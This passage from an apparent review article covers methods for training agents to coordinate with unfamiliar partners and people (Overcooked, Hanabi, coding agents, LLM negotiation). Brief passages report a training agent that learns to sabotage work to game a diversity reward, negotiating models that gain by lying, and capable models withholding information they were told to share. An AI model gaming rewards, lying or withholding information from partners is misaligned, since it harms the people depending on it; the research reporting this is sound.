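where r is the ordinary reward, π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, H is its entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. If two partners both walk clockwise, the entropy is zero. If one walks each way, it is 0.69. But it is also 0.69 if both partners choose a direction at random, so the bonus can reward randomness as well as distinct habits.

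Zhang and colleagues used a measure that subtracts the partners' average individual entropy, giving 0.69 for the pair with opposite habits and zero for the pair that chooses at random. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar partners in a maximum-entropy group of eight differed by only 0.005, so the bonus did not prevent near-duplicates.

Partners may also need to want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* explains why a fictitious co-play agent ruined the soup of someone who used only tomatoes. Tomato soup took longer to make, so every partner in the agent's training pool had learned to make onion soup. The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each practice partner a private reward

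Σ wₖ × φₖ

where φₖ records whether event k has happened and wₖ is a randomly chosen weight. For example, a partner might gain points for picking up tomatoes and lose points for picking up onions. It learns alongside a teammate that earns only the normal reward. The program discards partners that behave too similarly, and then the main agent practises with the rest, earning the normal reward.

The paper proves that for any fixed policy, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. The proof does not apply to people who adapt during a game, and in practice the method covers only preferences about events that the designers list. Participants nonetheless rated the method's agent the most helpful of those they tried.

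### Different conventions without sabotage

Two partners can behave differently without needing different responses. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of cooks who take different routes but divide the work in the same way. Their method, CoMeDi, therefore adds conventions one at a time and rewards each new one for scoring badly when paired with the earlier ones.

On its own, this reward encourages cheating. Suppose a cook starts each game by leaving a plate in an odd place, and its usual partner always picks it up. If the plate stays there, the cook can tell that it has a different partner and stop working. The pair then earns credit for a new convention, even if the two normally cook exactly like an earlier pair. Practising with such a cook would not help an agent work with people.

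CoMeDi prevents this with mixed-play. Some training games begin with a random mixture of moves from play with the usual partner and play with another one. At a random moment, the game switches without warning to play with the usual partner, and from then on the pair earns points for cooperating. A missed signal is therefore no longer a safe reason to stop working. Each new convention π maximizes

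J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*) + β × M(π, π*)

Here π* is the earlier convention that works best with π, M is the score after the switch, and α and β are weights. In a simple game on a line of five spaces, an agent following a convention trained without mixed-play deliberately stepped off the line in 16 percent of games with an unfamiliar partner, while an agent whose convention was trained with mixed-play never did.

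Sarkar and colleagues trained a CoMeDi agent on eight conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play and 2.08 for ordinary self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25, lower than with the CoMeDi agent (p = 0.045).

The researchers also checked which of the eight conventions people used. Twenty participants most often followed the first, which came from ordinary self-play, while three mostly followed the eighth and two the third. Three of the conventions matched almost nothing people did. The self-play agent still did badly because nobody followed a single convention throughout. CoMeDi's variety helped its agent cope with these departures, but the researchers could learn which conventions were worth practising only by testing with people.

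Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, can use human recordings to make this choice. It trains a generative model on games played by simulated players, representing each player's strategy as a short list of numbers. New lists produce new practice partners. The researchers then train the model further on a small set of human games, adjusting either the whole model or only the part that turns the numbers into actions. This makes the partners play more like people without requiring enough recordings to build them from scratch. In the Counter Circuit test described earlier, an agent trained with these partners did better with people than agents from older methods that used only simulated partners.

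### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept ordinary self-play but changed the kitchen from game to game. They first tried this in a small game where two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on different green squares. If the grid is fixed, agents in one self-play run may learn that the red player goes up and the blue player goes down, while agents in another run learn the reverse.

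A fictitious co-play agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves, but it fails when the squares move. Jha and colleagues trained agents with the players and squares in random positions, so a rule such as "red goes up" was of little use. In the original grid, which they had excluded from training, these agents reached 93.1 percent of the maximum score with separately trained partners, compared with 95.5 percent for perfect adaptation.

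The method did worse when there were more ways to coordinate. In a version where players could use either two green squares or two pink ones, its score in the original grid fell to 40.4 percent. That was still better than fictitious co-play (25.1 percent) and ordinary self-play (8.3 percent), but changing the setting had not solved the problem of choosing between equally good plans.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving counters at random. It ensures that the cooks can reach what they need, sometimes rotates the kitchen, and excludes the original five. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Agents trained by fictitious co-play in a single kitchen scored nothing in 100 new ones. Jha and colleagues suggest that such agents learn particular movements, such as going to the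 third square from the left, rather than the general steps of making soup.

Eighty people then played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens had not trained on either layout, yet it scored higher with people than a fictitious co-play agent that had (p < 0.001). It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do.

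People still rated the agents trained across kitchens highest. They rated a version with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01). The version without this practice collided with people least often. The researchers suggest that getting out of a person's way can lower the score when that person has a poor plan, which may explain why the agents people liked best did not score highest.

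In the first attempt to vary partners as well as settings, Jha and colleagues made the practice partner act at random half the time, and the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that learning from both kinds of variety needs a larger network and more training.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang and colleagues later combined the two successfully in a method called CECP (cross-environment co-play). They trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens and kept an early, middle and late version of each. A new agent then practised with these 18 fixed partners, again across many kitchens. Its training maximizes

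average score over partners and kitchens − λ × prediction loss

The second term trains the agent to predict the next state of the kitchen from what it has seen and its own next action. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened. Suppose a partner holding an onion next to a pot puts it in. An agent that gave this a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The agent therefore has to learn what partners tend to do as well as how kitchens work. Removing this term clearly lowered cross-play scores.

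The researchers also used a foraging task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as CECP agents. Varying the positions did not stop self-play from producing private conventions, perhaps because an agent can learn a rule for choosing a goal that works wherever the goals are. A separately trained partner may have learned a different rule.

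Seventy-three people played Overcooked in either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring kitchen, each playing one game with each of six agents, including CECP. Although CECP had not practised in either kitchen, it scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training, CoMeDi, cross-environment self-play and PACE, a method that rewards agents for identifying their partner. People also found CECP more adaptable and less frustrating, and felt that it got in their way less.

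However, the human test didn't include E3T, which had outscored cross-environment self-play in the 2025 study, or any agent trained on human recordings, so it doesn't show whether CECP can replace human data. CECP's partners were less varied than CoMeDi's by Zhang and colleagues' measure (0.299 against 0.429), so more varied partners don't necessarily produce a better agent.

Part of CECP's success may come from judging how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal activity whether it was playing with an early, middle or late partner, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. In one situation, the nearest pot held one onion and another pot held two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot, which the partner could then fill. With a weak partner, it more often walked to the other pot and finished that soup itself.

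*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) builds this kind of adjustment into the agent's design. One part of the agent observes the partner and selects a general way of playing, and another part chooses the individual moves. An extra reward keeps the ways of playing distinct. The researchers report that their agent outperformed earlier methods with both simulated partners and people.

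### Blocking the usual route

Kang and colleagues create different partners by making parts of the game costly. Suppose most self-play agents carry onions along the right side of a kitchen. A penalty for going there leads a partner to find another route or divide the work differently. For a blocked state b, the partner's reward at state s becomes

r − α / (distance between s and b + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The main agent pays no penalty. It practises equally with copies of itself and with these restricted partners.

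Blocking the only source of plates would produce a useless partner, so the program estimates how much each block lowers the expected score. By the end of training, if one block lowers the score by 2 points more than another, the program chooses it about a seventh as often.

The researchers first tested state blocking in a game where four agents start at the centre of a grid and must cover four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 in cross-play, while those trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957. The researchers then compared cross-play scores in Overcooked.

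| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| Cross-environment self-play | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

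In a study with 40 people, each participant played a one-minute game with each of the seven agents in all five standard kitchens. State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per soup and the best ratings for teamwork.

These comparisons favour state blocking because the researchers tuned its settings separately for each kitchen and trained the cross-environment agent on variations of only five kitchens, whereas the original method used a vast number. Training times also differed from those in earlier studies. E3T did better than fictitious co-play with human partners in Jha and colleagues' study but had lower cross-play scores in all four kitchens here, so the ranking of these methods is not settled.

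### What designers still supply

Fictitious co-play, CECP and state blocking show that agents can learn to work well with people in these kitchens without human recordings or live human partners in training. The designers still rely on their own knowledge of people when they decide to include beginners as partners, list the preferences a partner might have and choose which kitchens to generate. Strouse and colleagues warn that selecting partners by hand can introduce the researchers' biases. They also used scores with a human clone, among other partners, to help choose which agents to test with people, so human data influenced that choice even though the agents did not train on it.

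The designers also choose the reward. Strouse and colleagues note that their method may produce poor partners for people whose goals differ from those rewarded in training. For example, practising with more partners that all want onion soup would not prepare an agent for someone who wants tomato soup.

Kitchens also make it fairly easy to adapt, because an agent can see its partner's movements and a wrong guess usually wastes only a few seconds. Two drivers who must each choose a side of the road before they can see each other can't adapt this way. An agent that has practised with equal numbers of left-keeping and right-keeping drivers will match half of them whichever side it chooses, so training gives it no reason to prefer either. It would still need to find out which side local drivers use.

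Simulated partners have helped less in games that depend on agreed signals. Fictitious co-play did not close the gap in OvercookedV2, where one cook has to tell the other which soup to make. In two-player Hanabi tests with human proxies, it did better than ordinary self-play but clearly worse than an agent trained as a best response to a clone of human play, even though the clone learned from only a small sample of human games. Even a poor clone can show an agent some of what people mean by their hints, and self-play alone does not train partners to use those meanings.

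## Language models and conventions learned from human text

A designer who has no recordings of people playing a game can still use a language model trained on human text. Such a model has learned how people use words and what they commonly expect of each other. For example, it is likely to connect "three" with the third ball in a row, even if it has never seen anyone play. This approach anchors an agent to text instead of the recorded moves used in human-regularized self-play. Text covers far more tasks than game records do, but it contains less detail about most of them, and people never write down some of their habits.

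### Steering self-play with an instruction

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces InstructRL, a method that uses a language model to guide self-play towards a convention that a person has described. The paper illustrates the method with a game called Say-Select. Alice can see which of five balls are worth 1 point and which are worth −1, but Bob can't. On each turn Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table worth −1.

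Most people would take ball 3 when Alice says "3" and stop when she repeats a number, because that ball is now worth −1. But many other codes earn just as much, and ordinary training produced arbitrary ones that worked perfectly when an agent played with copies of itself.

To use InstructRL, the researchers wrote an instruction for Bob, "I should select the same number as my partner". On each turn, a program added Alice's latest number, and a language model estimated the probability p(a) of each action Bob might take next. Bob then chose the action with the highest value of

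Q(a) + λ × log p(a)

where Q(a) is the score he has learned to expect and λ is 0.25. If the model gave the matching ball a probability of 0.6 and another ball 0.1, the matching ball would have an advantage of 0.25 × log 6, or about 0.45 points. Early in training, when Alice's numbers mean nothing yet and all the balls look equally good to Bob, an advantage of this size decides which one he takes. Alice then learns that saying "3" gets her ball 3.

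In all ten training runs, Bob learned to take the ball Alice named and to stop when she repeated a number. He learned the stopping rule from the reward, because the instruction doesn't cover it and the small language model could not infer it.

In Hanabi, experienced players often use one kind of hint, colour or number, for cards to play and the other for cards to keep. Hu and Sadigh trained one agent with an instruction to treat colour hints as signals to play, and another with the same instruction for number hints. They used a version of GPT-3.5 only to judge whether an action fitted the instruction and the partner's last move. The agents learned everything else through self-play. The two agents averaged 23.8 and 23.9 points when playing with copies of themselves, about the same as an agent trained without an instruction (24.0).

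Ten people then played one game with each of three agents. They read the instruction for one of the two instructed agents but not for the other.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction in training | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, but the person had not read the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the person had read the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the statement that the agent followed its instruction 6.0 on average, and the statement that reading the instruction helped them 6.2. The 10.9-point gain from reading the instruction has a standard error of about 4 because there were so few games, so its true size is uncertain.

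The language model helped by producing an agent whose habits fit into a few sentences, which a person could learn before the game. People who hadn't read the instruction did no better with this agent than with the ordinary one. Hu and Sadigh did not test whether describing the ordinary agent's habits would also have helped. That description would have been more complicated, because the ordinary agent used both kinds of hint to mark playable cards.

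### Models that disagree about what is natural

Language models can also play a game from a written description, without any training on it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested in nine small games whether separate models would cooperate when playing this way. Text agents chose each action as they played, while code agents wrote a complete policy as a program in one attempt. The researchers told both kinds of agent to aim for high scores with independently developed partners.

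One of the games was the cat-and-dog game used to test off-belief learning, in which Alice can signal with a light without losing points or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. If they haven't agreed on what the light means, she should show him the animal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then used "light on" for the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted "light on" as naturally meaning the dog. Some other models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information.

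Even copies of the same model did not reliably share a code. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal about 75 percent of the time at first, but only about 5 percent of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was another copy of itself. Instead, it turned on the light for both animals, as if its copy would understand the signal, even though the signal had no consistent meaning.

The code agents often relied on the order of words. Some paired the cat with "on" because they treated each as the first of its pair. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they paired the cat with "off". A rule based on alphabetical order can also reverse in translation, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

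Names can help when every agent uses them the same way. In one game, separately written programs all matched A with 1 and C with 2 and scored nearly the maximum, while methods that ignore names can achieve only a safer, lower payoff. But a name or marking can also favor a different choice than the payoffs do. In a game with several levers, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Either lever would work if both players chose it. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payoff.

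Other comparisons suggest that models share only some human expectations. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on games in which players must make matching choices without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but failed when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or culture. In a bargaining task in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people consistently settled at $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. Two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, tended towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side they played.

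Hayler and colleagues then gave their agents a short set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under these principles, agents were to avoid any action that relied on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. The agents then consistently showed Bob the animal. As text agents, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2 in five. However, the principles made agents too cautious in games where partners had to work out a convention as they played.

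### Writing a policy as a program

Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models and a different procedure. They used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing files and running programs. Each agent received the rules of a game and a template for a policy. It wrote a program, ran games between copies of that program, and used the results to revise it for up to two hours. It had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code.

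The instructions said the finished program would play with independently written partners. The coding agent could measure only the self-play score, but had to submit the version it judged most likely to do well with those partners. In the final games, the program chose every move without the language model.

Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, with the instructions worded differently each time so that identical prompts could not explain agreement between the programs. The table shows average cross-play scores in OvercookedV2, the version of the cooking game with hidden recipes. The two coding agents shown used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

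| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Best earlier method tested | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

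Ordinary self-play agents cooked well with copies of themselves, scoring between 145 and 195, but failed with unfamiliar partners. The coding agents' programs usually scored only slightly lower when they changed partners. Programs written by different models also worked together, and pairing GPT-6 Astra's programs with Claude Fable 5.1's gave the best results across the games.

In the kitchens with a recipe button, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted a penalty to press it instead of relying on a private signal, but only when a new batch was due or the cook was adding the wrong ingredient.

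In the Test-Time Protocol Formation kitchens, which have no button, one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs assigned probabilities to 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner was not signalling at all, and updated them after deliveries. In another program, the cook who knew the recipe changed its signal if the pot stayed empty for 20 steps or the other cook started with the wrong ingredient. While writing one program, Claude Fable 5.1 also built alternative partners to test it with, including some that moved at half speed, though it had not been told to practise with varied partners.

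None of these strategies depends on a particular human convention. The models may have learned from human text a general understanding of how to ask questions, check for misunderstandings and correct them, but the experiment cannot separate this from their programming skill.

Chirra and colleagues also tested Yokai, in which two players inspect and move hidden cards and give hints to group all the cards by colour. Each cell gives the agents' score with copies of themselves, then their cross-play score.

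| Version of Yokai | Ordinary self-play | Other-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 7.5, 1.6 | 6.6, 4.8 | 7.5, 7.3 | 7.0, 7.0 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | Not reported | 0.0, 0.0 | 6.3, 6.5 | 7.1, 6.9 |
| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0, 0.0 | Not reported | 8.2, 8.0 | 8.4, 8.0 |

In an earlier study, pairs of people had an average score of 5.7 in 25 games of the version with imperfect memory. The programs scored higher when paired with each other, but this doesn't show how well they would play with a person.

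### Supplying Hanabi's conventions in writing

Hanabi allows a more direct test of whether an agent can learn human conventions from text, because the H-Group community has written its conventions down. Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents H-Group's basic conventions, with worked examples, and gave others only the rules of the game. They then paired the resulting programs with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows those conventions, and with the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from human games. The table also includes hybrid agents, which combine a program with self-play.

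| Agent | Cross-play | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

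Even without the guide, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points with Will-Hanabi, while agents trained by off-belief learning scored about 5. The model probably already knew some of the conventions, since it earned 86 percent of the available points on questions about them in a separate recall test. With the guide, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi averages with a copy of itself.

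The programs also learned the finesse from the guide, which is the move that off-belief learning agents rarely make. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the hint that starts a finesse in 0.35 percent of suitable situations without the guide and 43 percent with it. The other players then completed the move about three quarters of the time.

The guide made little difference with the AH2AC2 proxies, though. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1's fell by 1.2. Neither change is more than about 1.5 times its standard error, so both could be due to chance. The guide may have had little effect because it describes only what beginners should do, while the proxies learned from what people did in their games, including advanced moves and departures from the rules. An agent that follows a community's written rules may still misread its members.

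A model also has to be capable enough to turn a guide into a working program. Programs by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.8 points when paired with copies of themselves, but 1.5 points when the model was given the conventions.

### Combining the program with self-play

The programs scored lower with each other than the best self-play agents do. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game has revealed, but that a neural network can learn to do so from billions of practice moves. They therefore trained a network by self-play and used the program to steer the network's choice of conventions.

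Training minimizes a quantity called the loss. For the hybrid, it is

self-play loss − λ × average of log π(a_code)

The self-play loss falls as the network learns to score higher. On each turn of the network's practice games, the program outputs the action it would take, a_code, and π(a_code) is the network's probability of choosing that action. With λ at 0.2, the second term adds 0.02 to the loss when this probability is 0.9 and 0.92 when it is 0.01. The network can still choose a different action if that improves its score enough.

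The hybrid's penalty stays finite as long as the network gives some probability to the program's choice. The KL penalty in piKL, by contrast, would be infinite if the network gave any probability to an action that the anchor never takes, so the network could not improve on a program that names one action per turn.

The hybrids scored about 24 in cross-play and about 22 with Will-Hanabi, more than Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. They also did better with the human proxies than the programs did. In a separate evaluation by the developers of AH2AC2, the best response to a clone trained on their full collection of human games scored 22.59 with the proxies. The hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra scored 21.75 without training on any recorded games, although the two evaluations may not be directly comparable.

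Self-play did not improve on the program in every setting. With five players, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra averaged 20.0 with Will-Hanabi, while the model's programs alone averaged 20.9.

### Why the objective still matters

In experiments by Chirra and colleagues, greater ability helped a model exploit private habits or avoid them, depending on its objective. The researchers repeated the OvercookedV2 experiment with an instruction to maximize the self-play score, and submitted the program that scored highest with a copy of itself. Stronger models wrote programs with higher self-play scores but a wider gap between self-play and cross-play scores. When instructed to suit unknown partners, stronger models achieved higher cross-play scores.

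Hayler and colleagues had also told their agents to prepare for independent partners, so the right objective isn't always enough. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the difference came from better models or from the chance to revise, and their results show that both contributed. When three models wrote programs for ten versions of the games, the revised programs had higher cross-play scores than the single-attempt programs in 25 of the 30 comparisons. GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt programs still beat the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method in nine of the ten versions.

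Progress has been less consistent in the cat-and-dog game. Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to show Bob the animal. GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, yet wrote successful cooking programs for Chirra and colleagues, possibly because a cook can notice and correct a misunderstanding, while Alice has only one chance to send the right signal.

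### Did the models already know the games?

Descriptions of these benchmarks may have been in the language models' training data, so Chirra and colleagues tested what the models could recall. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe what made each one difficult. Two Claude models named all six, but no model could draw any of them exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play.

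These results make it unlikely that the models had simply memorized solutions, but they do not show how much the models relied on shared background knowledge, such as descriptions of the original Overcooked or common ways of programming. Programs may follow the same conventions because the models that wrote them learned from similar text, and a human partner would not necessarily share all of those conventions.

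No people played with the programs. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in real-world settings.

### Negotiating with business students

Researchers have tested language models with people more often in negotiation, where companies already use them. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) note that procurement professionals use AI tools to negotiate with suppliers over non-critical purchases.

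In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. The students and GPT-5 exchanged messages for up to six rounds. The researchers measured how the two sides divided the surplus, the total amount by which a deal improved on what each side could get elsewhere.

In the first task, students sold a property to GPT-5 and bargained only over the price. They reached a deal in 92.1 percent of 89 negotiations. In the main analysis, which covered 68 of these negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus. Some students faced a version of GPT-5 with extra software for planning and for tracking the other side's preferences, but this did not significantly change the split.

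The second task was a job offer with several terms, so the two sides could gain by trading concessions. Students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and all of them faced the version of GPT-5 with extra software. They reached a deal in 51 of 55 negotiations. In the 40 negotiations analysed, students took 53.8 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

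GPT-5 did not show the stubbornness of the 2017 Facebook agents. The most aggressive of those agents reached a deal with people only 57 percent of the time, but that rate is not directly comparable with GPT-5's because the tasks and participants were different.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 outperformed trained students in the property task. However, the students were always the sellers, and no students played that task against each other, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer. In the job task, where the researchers assigned roles at random, GPT-5 had no clear advantage, though the coaching could also explain this.

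The researchers had 23 pairs of students negotiate with each other in a similar job task. On average, these pairs achieved 87 percent of the largest possible joint surplus, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 percent. These results show that GPT-5 cooperates well with itself, but not how much surplus it creates with a person.

The deal rate also doesn't measure whether people would want to negotiate with the model again. Language models assigned the paper's honesty and reputation scores by judging transcripts of negotiations between models. In those negotiations, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, and agents with better reputations tended to take a smaller one.

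### How people respond to a model

People may react differently to words from a machine than to the same words from a person. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) report that some studies find negotiations with AI closely resemble those between people, while others find important differences. They propose keeping an agent's warmth and dominance constant while varying whether its counterpart is a person or another AI. This could show, for example, whether a warm manner draws as much information from people as from other models.

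*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports that people rated negotiations more highly when a language model served as an "information fiduciary" (a fiduciary is someone trusted to act in another's interest). Participants negotiated in pairs, some of them with the model. The main analysis covered 319 participants who reached an agreement, and the table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

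| Question | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Fairness to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| Clarity of the agreement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the one for clarity were statistically significant. These ratings leave out people who failed to agree, who may have been the least satisfied. They also concern a model that helped two people bargain with each other, so they do not show that people would be as happy to bargain against a model.

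Less evidence exists about how well language models cooperate with people. In a trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of GPT-4o agents gained about as much from trade as groups of people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro agents gained less. People and models may reach similar totals through different habits, so this result does not show that they would trade well together.

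Models that write fluent human language can still be unhelpful. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told models to cooperate in a setting where they gained nothing by withholding information. Several capable models withheld it anyway. A small reward for sharing made these models more cooperative, while weaker models benefited more from explicit instructions about how to work together. Only models took part, but a person who depended on the withheld information would face the same problem.

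When a language model works alongside a person in real time, designers often have to supply some of the human conventions. *DPMT* (2025) describes an agent that cooks with a human player in a version of Overcooked. The agent chooses from 21 ready-made actions, such as cooking a particular soup, instead of controlling each step, so its designers have already divided the work into tasks a person would recognize.
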